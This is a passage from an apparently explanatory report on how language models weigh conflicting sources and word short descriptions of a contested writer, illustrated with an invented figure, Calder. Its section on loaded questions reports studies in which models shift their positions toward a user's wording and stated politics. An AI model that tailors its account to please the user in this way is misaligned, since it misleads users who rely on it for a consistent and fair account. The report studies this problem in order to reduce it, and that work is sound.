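For example, with invented numbers, a model might give the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither date has a source. If that rises to 70% when 1986 comes from a civil registry and 1987 from a social media user, the source preference is 15 percentage points in the registry's favour. Subtracting the 55% removes the effect of anything else that made the model favour 1986, such as a tendency to pick the first option. Each pair also appeared in both orders.

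All 13 models favoured claims with a source over claims without one. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also tended to side with the newspaper that had the larger circulation or the user who had more followers. When the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just responding to a larger number.

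A model would count it against Calder that he is an individual, but seeing "600,000 subscribers" next to his name could make it favour him over a less popular writer. Neither fact helps establish whether he quoted the study correctly.

The ranking suited many of the questions in the experiment, because a civil registry is the best source for a date of birth. It would work poorly for describing a Turkish journalist whom the government has driven out of mainstream outlets, because it would put the government's account first. Schuster and colleagues didn't test cases like this. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but warn that interest groups can capture them and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than official sources.

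The models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option, and seven of the 13 gave it a probability below 4%. Asking a model which source it trusts is also unreliable. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between conflicting claims.

### The same claim twice

The ranking broke down as soon as the weaker source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the top of the ranking against the bottom, in three arrangements:

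| What the model saw | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the claim | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same claim shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above a single copy | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, every model sided with the social media users. In the third, the models stayed with the government, although as many people disagreed with it as in the first. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of people behind them. Five copies of the same newspaper story in a search for Calder could sway a model in this way, and so could five copies of a flattering profile on fan sites.

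The researchers then told the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to answer a question with repeated text the way the original model answered it without the repetition. They combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. In tests of government sources against claims with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, but the model's preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. In tests against social media users, the preference for government sources rose instead, from 3.4 points to 9.1, so the side effects are hard to predict. The researchers tried the remedy on only one small model.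 They also acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked in their simple setting, though real articles are rarely exact duplicates.

More recent experiments suggest that some models are less swayed by exact copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of them after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger but no longer new model, went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. But when the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every false claim. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because such reports might really be independent, and the model had no other information about these people. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models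 heavily discount exact repetition. Rewording is therefore probably the harder problem, and newspapers routinely reword each other's stories.

### The same article under another name

Schuster and colleagues used fictional sources so that no real outlet's reputation would affect the results. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied those reputations directly. The researchers collected news on 3,855 events from AllSides, an American site that pairs coverage from the left, centre and right. Twelve models, acting as news editors, chose which of three articles on each event best met journalistic standards. The researchers showed the outlets' names in some rounds, hid them in others, and swapped them between articles in still others.

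Swapping the names on two articles separates the effect of the name from that of the writing. Suppose a model has to choose between two articles and picks the one from a famous paper 80 times out of 100. The tester then swaps the names and repeats the test. The model would pick the same article 80 times if only the writing mattered, and 20 times if only the name did. A result of 35 would mean that the name affected the choice more than the writing did.

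In the experiment, outlet names had a large effect on many of the models and a weaker one on the smallest. Right-leaning articles did well when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. But the names didn't account for the whole skew against right-leaning articles. Khan and colleagues describe them as adding to it, so something in the articles themselves may also have played a part.

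One version of the instructions told the models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". It made little difference, and sometimes the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. Yet models can follow instructions about what to favour. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to choose between Amazon sellers by price, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48.4% without that instruction. A plausible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that "choose by price" gives a model a criterion, while "don't be biased" leaves the source's name visible without specifying how much it should count.

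Other general instructions have done no better. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that telling six models to "critically evaluate all sources" had no meaningful effect. Detailed lists of statistical checks made some models more suspicious of impossible figures, but also of sound ones. In a small trial reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), having a model rate the trustworthiness of its documents before answering raised its score on a test of truthfulness only from 85.03 to 85.19.

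Khan's models also had to pick one whole article about an event, whereas a description of a person like Calder can use several and attribute each claim. The instructions asked about journalistic standards, to which an outlet's name is arguably relevant. All the sources were publications, so the experiment can't show how a model would treat a writer's own account of a dispute. But it does show that changing the outlet's name can change how a model treats the same text. A model choosing which of two articles about Calder to rely on may therefore decide partly by the outlets' names.

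### When a name is good evidence

Some of this preference is reasonable. Suppose a newspaper reports, citing unnamed colleagues, that Calder's last employer paid him to leave. Calder denies it, and there is no document to check. If the newspaper has been right about such things 95% of the time and Calder 65% of the time, and only one of them can be right, the newspaper's version has about a 91% chance of being true. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes nothing else favours either side.) A model that ignored who was making each claim would have to treat the two versions as equally likely.

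Models can also adjust their preferences to the subject. When Khan and colleagues had them choose papers for a seminar, the models picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. The researchers take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, but this example shows why it would be a mistake to object to all of them.

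A source's good track record is most useful when the model can't check a claim. Once the model can compare Calder's quotation with the medical study, the newspaper's track record adds very little. The track record is also relevant only if the claim really came from that source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a statement, even when nothing confirms the attribution. A model could therefore give a page's claim more weight because the page says "according to Reuters", even if Reuters never reported it.

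Models differ widely in how they use a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two sources that disagreed, along with a history of how often each had been right, and then swapped the histories. GPT-6 Sol switched to the other source every time, while Qwen3.8-27B never did, although it correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time. A developer therefore has to test the particular model, and a test that only asks it to identify the better source would not show whether it uses that information when the sources disagree.

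### Reading the passage before the articles about it

Many apparent conflicts disappear when the model uses each source only for the question it can answer, as the divided standard requires. For example, an exact quotation doesn't disprove a critic's claim that the essay is dishonest, because the critic may object to something Calder left out.

The model should read the disputed passage before any summary of it. Pradhan and Goley's main experiment suggests why. They showed models a figure based on 2,400 customers with an impossibly small margin of error, about 0.03 percentage points. When asked to review that claim alone, all six models caught the flaw at least 95% of the time. But when the claim appeared in a conversation with three other sources, the models usually failed to question it, and even when they did question it, they often relied on it anyway. Across this and two similar scenarios,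 impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

Similarly, a model that could easily confirm that Calder's quotation matches the study might fail to do so when it is also given a dozen angry newspaper articles. The developer can prevent this by making the comparison a separate step. The model gets only the essay and the study, records whether the quotation is accurate and what Calder left out, and only then reads the articles.

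### From forty articles to fifteen

Next, the model traces each claim in the articles to its origin, because copying is very common in news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, and the true share is higher because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Among the genuine copies in a sample they classified, the largest groups were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, and other licensed material.

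Suppose that 26 of the 31 articles about Calder's dispute, including the original, rest on a single report. Those 26 count as one account. With the five other articles on the dispute, that makes six, and the nine articles on other subjects bring the total to 15. The dispute's share falls from 78% to 40%. All these figures are invented, and the result depends on what the tracing turns up:

| How the model counts | Accounts of the dispute | Other accounts | Dispute's share |
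|---|---|---|---|
| Every article | 31 | 9 | 78% |
| One per origin | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| One per origin, but three of the 26 papers did their own checking | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| One per origin, and four of the nine other articles reprint one profile | 6 | 6 | 50% |

The last row is a reminder to trace the harmless articles as carefully as the hostile ones. Calder's own evidence needs the same care, because if he cites four medical papers in his defence, they may all analyse the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models give too much weight to further reports from a trial they have already counted, and recommends counting the underlying studies.

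The 40% is the share of independent reporting that concerns the dispute. It doesn't determine how much of the description should cover the dispute, since 26 newspapers may have reprinted a story because their editors thought it important. It also doesn't show whether the accusation is true, because even a single report can be right.

Software can find exact and lightly edited copies, but rewritten stories are harder to detect. In tests by Metales and colleagues, a program that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A second method looked for names and numbers that were missing from the earlier article. It caught most of the machine-written versions but only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add details. A model therefore also has to look for phrases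 such as "first reported by", identical quotations, and shared mistakes. For example, if eight papers give the same wrong date for the disputed essay, their reporters probably didn't open it.

Many models don't trace claims to their origins well without help. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave 12 models sets of five pages that all depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the claim as established in between 29% and 96% of cases, while the other five did so in at most 5%. In a stricter test, they wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations between pages showed whether they shared an origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus treated claims with a shared origin very differently from claims with two independent origins.

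Showing a model which page cited which helped surprisingly little. GPT-4o-mini, the worst performer, still called the claim established in 22 of 30 cases, but it never did so when the researchers told it that the claim had a single weak origin. A developer can therefore have a capable model trace the citations once and pass on its conclusion, such as "26 of these articles repeat one report", along with the links. That conclusion has to be right, because the model writing the answer may follow it without checking.

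A developer who does none of this still determines how much each source counts. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that every decision about how to split pages or handle reprinted articles sets that weight. A system that passes on all 26 articles separately gives the original report 26 chances to influence the answer.

### When another report adds something

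Counting every origin only once can discard evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) distinguishes this mistake, which comes from treating a new observation as a repetition, from the opposite mistake of counting evidence twice by treating a repeated report as new.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the cases between the two. In their example, three reports from the same source agree, and each is right 65% of the time. Their combined value depends on the correlation between their errors, which ranges from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (always right or wrong together). The last column of the table shows the effect on a claim that starts with a 50% chance of being true.

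| Correlation between errors | Value in independent reports | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost perfectly. This made their estimates worse when the errors were independent, because they discarded useful evidence. A warning can also be too strong. Without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most of the false claims on the strength of one report. When Metales and colleagues told it that three reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim, including the true ones.

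A newspaper that prints an agency story unchanged adds almost nothing to the evidence that the story is true. A paper adds evidence if its reporter compared Calder's essay with the study, obtained the emails between Calder and his editor, or found a witness whom the first paper hadn't interviewed. The new material has to concern the disputed claim. A paragraph about Calder's childhood makes an article look independent, but it doesn't confirm that he misquoted anyone. Two papers that spoke to the same unnamed colleague count as one source, even if their wording is completely different.

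Even when reporters check a claim themselves, their reports usually remain partly dependent on one another. Five reporters who each read the essay may still rely on the same expert to interpret the study, so their articles count as more evidence than one independent report but less than five. Nobody can measure the correlation for a real dispute, so a figure such as 2.3 reports would be falsely precise. The model can instead record which papers checked the quotation, which only repeated the accusation, and which it couldn't classify.

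### Hiding the names

Finally, the developer can test whether the outlets' names affected the result. The developer replaces the names, including that of Calder's newsletter, with labels such as "Source 1" and has the model judge the dispute again from the same documents. The developer should repeat both versions a few dozen times.

If the judgement stays the same without the names, they probably had little effect. If it changes, which judgement to trust depends on the claim. The judgement without names is probably better when the essay and the study are both available, because the model could compare them directly. When the accusation rests on unnamed colleagues, the outlet's record is a large part of the evidence, so the judgement with names may be better.

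Deleting the names from the top of the page is not enough to hide who published or wrote an article. The text may include "told this newspaper", or the model may recognise a well-known story from its training. If Calder writes "my essay" in the first sentence of his reply, it will be obvious that the reply is his. The names also help to show which papers share an owner or reprint the same agency, so the model has to finish tracing the articles before the names are hidden.

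## Wording the description: labels, attribution and proportion

Once the model has weighed its sources, it has perhaps a hundred words to describe Calder, the invented writer. A short description usually starts with a noun that identifies the person, sometimes with a political adjective, then gives the size of the audience, the main ideas, any disputes, and what other people think of the work. Checking each part for accuracy isn't enough because, as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, there are plenty of ways to deceive people using only true facts.

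### The noun

The model could call Calder an essayist, a writer, a commentator, an activist or a newsletter publisher. A specific label is more informative, while a broad one such as "writer" is harder to dispute. "Journalist" is especially awkward because it suggests that the person checks facts and asks people for their side of the story, so using it also praises the person. But withholding it can be unfair. Many of the creators whom Turkish survey respondents named had lost their place in mainstream outlets, and it would be wrong to call those who still report online "former journalists".

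One useful test is to imagine the same work in a national newspaper. The paper would call Calder a columnist or an essayist, whereas "newsletter publisher" describes only how he delivers his work. By the same test, someone who mostly organises protests and occasionally writes a post is an activist, even if "writer" sounds more respectable.

A verb often avoids the problem. "Calder writes a newsletter of essays about medicine" tells readers what he does without admitting him to a profession or keeping him out of one. (His subject is invented, like everything else about him.)

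### The political adjective

A political label is useful when it helps readers know what to expect. Readers of an essay on tax will probably want to know that its author is a socialist, but introducing a cookery writer as a socialist would suggest that politics affects the recipes.

Conservatives often complain that they are labeled by their politics while progressives are simply called "writers". Silent Lunch compares Wikipedia's opening lines on Ben Shapiro and Mehdi Hasan, then gives a second example from the *New York Times* opinion pages. Wikipedia called Bret Stephens a "conservative columnist", but described Jamelle Bouie, Nicholas Kristof, M. Gessen and Ezra Klein simply as journalists or commentators. The second comparison is better because all five write for the same newspaper, but the entries were found by scrolling, not by counting every columnist. The difference may also have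 an innocent explanation, since being conservative sets Stephens apart on a mostly liberal opinion page, and the articles that Wikipedia's editors cite may introduce him that way. It can still mislead, because readers who see political labels on only one side may conclude that the other side has no politics.

Systematic counts of political labels in newspapers have produced conflicting results. In 2002 the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg found that American papers labeled liberal legislators somewhat more often than conservative ones. A year later, David Brady and Jonathan Ma found the reverse for senators in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Both counts are more than 20 years old and cover politicians, whose party is usually printed next to their name. David Rozado's later study of Wikipedia measured how positive the text around a name was, not whether the name got an adjective.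 The complaint is therefore plausible for particular outlets, but this evidence can't show that chatbots describe writers this way.

The developer can test a description by writing the same sentence about someone with opposite politics who does similar work. An adjective can stay if it also fits that person, but should probably be cut from both descriptions if it would look odd there. Adjectives can also change meaning between countries. "Liberal" usually means left of centre in the United States, but in France it often means someone who favours free markets. For an international audience, naming a position, such as "supports higher taxes on wealth", is safer.

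### Contentious labels

The stakes are higher with a contentious label such as "extremist" or "conspiracy theorist". Suppose that 20 of the 31 articles about Calder's dispute call him a conspiracy theorist because he argues that drug companies hide trials with bad results. (The 20 articles and the argument are invented.) The model could handle the label in four ways:

| Approach | What the model would write | Main weakness |
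|---|---|---|
| Use the label if reliable sources do | Calder is a conspiracy theorist. | Twenty papers may be repeating one reporter's word. |
| Attribute it | The newspaper that first reported the dispute calls Calder a conspiracy theorist. | The model still chooses whom to quote. |
| Describe the conduct | Calder argues that drug companies hide trials with bad results. | One example can make a pattern look like a single remark, or the reverse. |
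| Apply a stated definition | Calder is a conspiracy theorist, meaning someone who repeatedly alleges secret plots without evidence. | People dispute the definition too. |

People who favour using the label argue that readers want a summary and that avoiding an accurate word is euphemistic. Wikipedia's rule on labels comes closest to this position, but under its style manual, editors should also attribute the label in the text. Larry Sanger complained that editors had left out this attribution in the article on Dinesh D'Souza.

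Reuters and the BBC rely more on attribution, at least for the word "terrorist". Reuters lets its reporters discuss terrorism in general but not call a particular person, group or event terrorist unless they attribute the word. The BBC has a similar policy. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the broadcaster explained that it would not choose the word itself, but it did tell audiences that the British government bans Hamas as a terrorist organisation. Both organisations want reporters to describe what happened instead. They wrote these rules for coverage of violence, but part of the reasoning also applies to describing people who write newsletters. Governments in many countries call their critics terrorists or extremists, and a chatbot has users in those countries.

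Attribution only helps if readers can tell who applied the label. The Reuters Institute's description of Nick Fuentes began "someone often described as", without identifying who described him that way. The same label would mean quite different things coming from a court, a historian of fascism or a rival podcaster.

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has advised reporters both to define labels and to describe conduct. In 2016 it told them not to use "alt-right" without explaining the term. In 2019 it told them to check a statement against the definition of racism and, if it fit, to call it "racist" instead of "racially charged". It also advised against calling a person "a racist", because a statement is much easier to match to a definition than a person is.

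These policies make it harder to interpret a count of which reliable sources use a label. If careful news reporters avoid contentious labels, those labels will appear mostly in opinion columns and less careful papers, so the count will partly measure house style.

Describing Calder's conduct is clearly better than labelling him. Drug companies have left many unfavourable trials unpublished, so his argument is at least partly right, and calling him a "conspiracy theorist" would hide that. But describing conduct can also be too gentle. If someone has denied the Holocaust in dozens of broadcasts, quoting one remark would make a lasting theme look like a slip, so the model should report how often and over what period the person said it.

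A reasonable default is for the model to describe the person's conduct first. If a label had consequences of its own, such as a dismissal or a lawsuit, the model can add it and name who used it. The model should use a label in its own voice only if the person accepts it or their record clearly meets a published definition that the developer applies to everyone, including people who get favorable press. To test a draft, the developer can delete the label and check whether the reader would still know what the person did and how often. If so, the label was mostly adding disapproval.

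### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

AI companies have their own written rules on neutral wording, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive or controversial topics unless quoting or citing a source. It also told them to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, to give the strongest arguments for each, and to divide attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". It allowed them to share information about public figures that is generally public, but not private details, even those available somewhere online.

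The neutrality rule was a default that users and developers could override. In one of the document's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. The rule was stricter for ChatGPT itself, where the model had to keep other companies' customisation from introducing biases that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

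OpenAI has since revised the document. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October the company reorganised the whole text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced this change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had dropped most of its rules on style.

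In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also noted that the rules nobody can override now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. The similarity suggests that OpenAI's approach to neutral wording hasn't changed much, but individual sentences may have changed, so a developer who relies on the 2025 wording should check it against the current text.

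Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples of neutrality were similarly limited as a guide to describing people, since they covered dog adoption, taxes on the wealthy and affirmative action, but not a living writer. The closest was a question about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explained what a jirga does, why communities value it and why some of its rulings have drawn criticism. The rejected answer added that modern courts should probably replace it. The order of the approved answer would suit a contested figure fairly well, as long as the criticism gets as much detail as the praise.

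*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to offer balanced information on political questions and to use neutral rather than loaded terms. But Anthropic warns that this does not excuse false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. In separate guidance on politics, Anthropic says that Claude should be factually accurate on any topic and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

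Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training data. But such documents don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its models didn't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

The rules also leave the choice of sources largely open. OpenAI's passage on neutrality doesn't define "reliable sources" or specify whose acceptance counts. Many of Calder's 600,000 subscribers might accept views that few newspaper editors do. A developer could follow all of this guidance on wording and still base the description entirely on newspapers.

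### Reach, ideas and reception

Reach is the easiest part to word. A figure such as "600,000 newsletter subscribers" can be compared with others, while "popular" and "obscure" are opinions. Leaving the number out would hide why anyone is asking about Calder, but printing it without a source would treat his own count as verified, so the description can add "by his own count." The number also needs a unit, because subscribers, followers and weekly readers are different measures.

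In a summary of someone's main ideas, the verb often matters more than the noun. "Calder points out that doctors overprescribe" implies that he is right, while "Calder claims" suggests that he may not be. "Argues" suits an opinion and "wrote" suits a factual statement. Under Anthropic's Ideological Turing Test, which works well here, a regular reader should recognise the summary as a fair account of what Calder thinks. A critic should recognise it too, because a polite summary can leave out whatever made people angry.

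Descriptions often call a person "controversial" without telling the reader who objects or what they object to. Replacing the word with that information makes the sentence longer but far more useful. If the model can't find the information, it has little basis for using the word. Likewise, it should replace "acclaimed" with who praises the person and for what.

Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a test that could apply to the whole description. The model should find an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. In an invented example, 85% of Calder's critics and 35% of his subscribers approve of one draft, while 64% and 62% approve of another. The second draft comes much closer to passing, although fewer critics approve of it.

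Stray designed the test for controversial topics, and it needs some care when applied to people. Someone has to decide who counts as a side, and most of the public has no opinion about Calder. Both groups might also approve of a draft that fails to mention an error neither of them knows about. The test is therefore better suited to tone and emphasis than to questions of fact, which the model can settle by checking the evidence.

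### Reporting an exclusion

"Shut out by the mainstream media" is a conclusion that readers can't check. A better description would include who excluded the person, what they did, when, what reason they gave, and how the person responded, so that readers know where to look for both accounts. For Sanger, a model could write, "Wikipedia's editors banned him in June 2026 for recruiting outsiders to an internal debate, which he denies."

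The choice of verb can easily favour one side. A model that writes "silenced" or "cancelled" accepts the person's account, while one that writes "disgraced" accepts the critics'. "Banned" is correct when an organisation did ban someone, but it is too broad for Candace Owens in Australia, where "the government refused her a visa" is more precise. "Fired" and "quit" both go beyond the announcement of Tucker Carlson's departure from Fox News, so the model could write that he and the network parted in April 2023 and that the network described the decision as mutual.

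The order of events can also suggest a cause. A description of Ravish Kumar's resignation from NDTV should mention the Adani Group's takeover as context, but "forced out by Adani" would need further evidence. The model should also attribute stated reasons to the organisation that gave them, for example by writing that YouTube said it removed Fuentes for hate speech. If an outlet gave no reason, the model should say so instead of supplying one.

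A description should give the person's answer in about as much detail as the accusation. "He denies wrongdoing" is a poor summary if the person has published a detailed defence against a detailed charge. The description should also make clear what the exclusion covers. "Removed from YouTube" alone would mislead readers about Fuentes, who still reaches millions there as a guest.

Calder's case is different because no organisation announced anything. Newspapers have run 40 articles about him, so "ignored by the press" is false. "Blacklisted" would require evidence that editors agreed not to publish him. The model can write that no major newspaper has commissioned or reviewed his work. If he says he is blacklisted, it can attribute that claim to him.

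### Saying that a claim is wrong

False balance means presenting a settled question as an open one. Suppose, as an invented example, that Calder wrote in a disputed essay that a sleeping pill doubled the risk of falls, but the study he cited reports an increase of 20%. If a model has read both documents, writing "Critics say that Calder misquoted the study, but he disagrees" would be false balance, because the model knows that he misquoted it.

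The correction should appear right beside the claim, as in "Calder wrote that the pill doubled the risk, but the study reports a 20% increase." If it comes three sentences later, many readers will miss it. If the model attributes the 20% figure to newspapers, a fact anyone can check will look like an opinion. The description should still include Calder's reply, but the model has to check that too. If he says he meant patients over 80, and the study gives no separate figure for them, the description should include both his explanation and the lack of a separate figure.

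None of this justifies calling him "a spreader of medical misinformation", which judges his work as a whole when the model has checked only one figure. Saying "Calder has made only one error in 1,200 essays" would be just as unsupported, because it implies that somebody checked the other 1,199. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly said that models could explain that a theory had no factual support, but shouldn't offer "blanket condemnation". If the model checks a random sample of 50 of his claims and finds 15 false, it can report that result, which would justify a much broader warning than a single error does.

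To make plain statements, the model also has to know which questions are settled. Silent Lunch complains that Wikipedia described the idea that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory as speculation without supporting evidence, although the FBI and the US Department of Energy favoured a leak. Those agencies' opinions are a good reason not to write "falsely claims" about a podcaster who argues for a leak, though they don't prove the theory, and other agencies and many scientists have disagreed with them. The model could write that he "argues that the virus leaked from a laboratory, which remains disputed". If he also says that the vaccines contain microchips, the model should say plainly that this is false.

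### When the user's question is loaded

A loaded question can change even a carefully worded description. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones.

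These averages hide large differences:

| Models | Reversals in multiple-choice answers | Reversals in free text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, did so in less than 1%. A developer therefore can't assume that a closed model will keep its position. The free-text results are more relevant to descriptions but less certain, because other models judged which side each answer took. The reversal rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge.

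The study covered policy questions, not descriptions of people. The paired terms weren't exact synonyms, so some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to a slightly different question. Still, almost all of the average shifts were toward the user's wording, which random variation wouldn't produce.

Assumptions built into a question affected answers more than single words did. For the open-weight models, they moved answers by an average of 1.22 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88 for terminology. For eight of the ten models, these assumptions also had a stronger effect on free-text answers than on multiple-choice ones. "Why do newspapers keep lying about Calder?" may therefore distort a description more than "Who is the extremist Calder?", although none of the questions in this study were about a person.

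The models' answers also varied with the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave the models short biographies of imaginary users. When the biography called the user liberal or conservative, the answers moved towards that ideology. Answers to the two groups differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models in this test and by 0.61 and 0.68 points for the two closed ones. A chatbot that remembers its users' politics could similarly give Calder's admirers and critics different accounts of him.

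OpenAI has tested for part of this problem. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that the company's bias test checks whether ChatGPT amplifies a user's emotional political language, and also criticises OpenAI for never defining "bias".

A developer can reduce the risk by having the model write the description from the name alone, before it considers the rest of the question. The model then uses the same noun, labels and account of disputes for every user, and adjusts only the length and focus. If a user asks why Calder went to prison, the model should first explain that it found no record of a conviction. If the user keeps arguing, the model should be willing to change the description when the user produces a document, but not when they only repeat the accusation. To test this, the developer can ask the same question once as an admirer and once as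 a critic, and compare the nouns, the labels and the order of the facts.

### Four descriptions of Calder

The four descriptions below use the same invented facts. The first follows established media, giving each subject roughly the space that newspapers gave it:

> Calder is a controversial newsletter publisher whom many newspapers call a conspiracy theorist. He is best known for exaggerating the danger of a sleeping pill in an essay about a medical study, and several doctors accused him of frightening patients. He denies misquoting the study. He also writes about hospitals.

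The second goes by popularity:

> Calder is one of the world's most popular independent medical writers, with 600,000 loyal subscribers. In 1,200 essays, he has exposed how doctors overmedicate older people. Readers love his fearless honesty.

The third relies on his own writing:

> Calder is an essayist and independent researcher. In his 300 free essays, he argues that doctors prescribe too many drugs to older people. He says he checks every figure against the original study.

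The primary-source standard would also let the model open the medical study. But without the newspapers, the model would have no particular reason to check that one essay out of 300.

The fourth follows the divided standard:

> Calder writes a newsletter about medicine, which he says has 600,000 subscribers. In his free essays, he argues that doctors prescribe too many drugs to older people. In one essay he wrote that a sleeping pill doubled the risk of falls, but the study he cited reports a 20% increase. He says he meant patients over 80, for whom the study gives no separate figure. Most newspaper articles about him concern that essay. Several doctors accuse him of frightening patients, while two specialists in the care of older people have praised his explanations of research. No major newspaper has commissioned or reviewed his work.

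The table explains the changes.

| Earlier wording | Fourth description | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "newsletter publisher", "independent medical writer", "essayist and independent researcher" | "writes a newsletter of essays about medicine" | It describes the work. "Researcher" was his own term, and "independent" suggests that other writers aren't. |
| "controversial" | "Several doctors accuse him of frightening patients" | Readers learn who objects and why. |
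| "many newspapers call a conspiracy theorist" | Left out | The papers may have copied one another, and the argument behind the label is partly right. |
| "one of the world's most popular", "loyal" | "by his own count has 600,000 subscribers" | Nobody has ranked him against other writers, and a subscription doesn't prove loyalty. |
| "In 1,200 essays" | "In the essays that are free to read" | The model can't summarise the 900 essays it hasn't read. |
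| "exposed how doctors overmedicate" | "argues that doctors prescribe too many drugs" | "Exposed" treats his argument as proven. |
| "best known for" | "Most newspaper articles about him concern that essay" | His subscribers may know him for something else. |
| "exaggerating the danger" | "doubled" beside "a 20% increase" | Readers can see the size of the error for themselves. |
| "denies misquoting the study" | "meant patients over 80", with the missing figure | A specific reply is fairer to him and easier to check. |
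| "He says that he checks every figure" | Left out | The one figure the model checked was wrong, and it hasn't tested the promise more widely. |
| "Readers love his fearless honesty" | Praise from two specialists | They praised something specific and know the subject. |

The new sentence about commissions and reviews helps explain why so much of the coverage comes from one dispute, without alleging a blacklist. The fourth description has no political adjective because the essays are mainly about medicine. If Calder campaigned for a party, that would belong in the first sentence.

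Proportion is the least satisfactory part. The dispute takes up about three-quarters of the first description, none of the second or third, and nearly half of the fourth. That is a lot for one wrong figure, and most of the space goes to the correction and his reply. The share could reasonably shrink if he published a correction, or grow if a wider check found more errors. If the user wants only two sentences, the model could write:

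> Calder writes a newsletter about medicine that, by his own count, has 600,000 subscribers. He argues that doctors prescribe too many drugs to older people. Most newspaper articles about him concern an essay in which he overstated a study's finding about a sleeping pill.

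## Checking the description for errors and false accusations

The fourth description of Calder, the invented writer, makes at least a dozen separate claims in seven sentences, and the model could have got any of them wrong. A person or a second model has to check each claim, because a reader who knows that eleven are right will probably believe the twelfth.

### One claim at a time

The check has four steps:

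1. *Split the description.* "In one essay he wrote that a sleeping pill doubled the risk of falls, but the study he cited reports a 20% increase" contains three claims: that Calder wrote this, that he cited this study, and that the study reports 20%.
2. *Classify each claim* as a fact, a quotation, an attributed opinion or the model's own judgement. "Several doctors accuse him of frightening patients" is an attributed opinion, so the checker asks whether the doctors made the accusation, not whether they are right. "Overstated", in the two-sentence version, is the model's judgement (as any label would be), and it has to follow from facts that the checker has confirmed.
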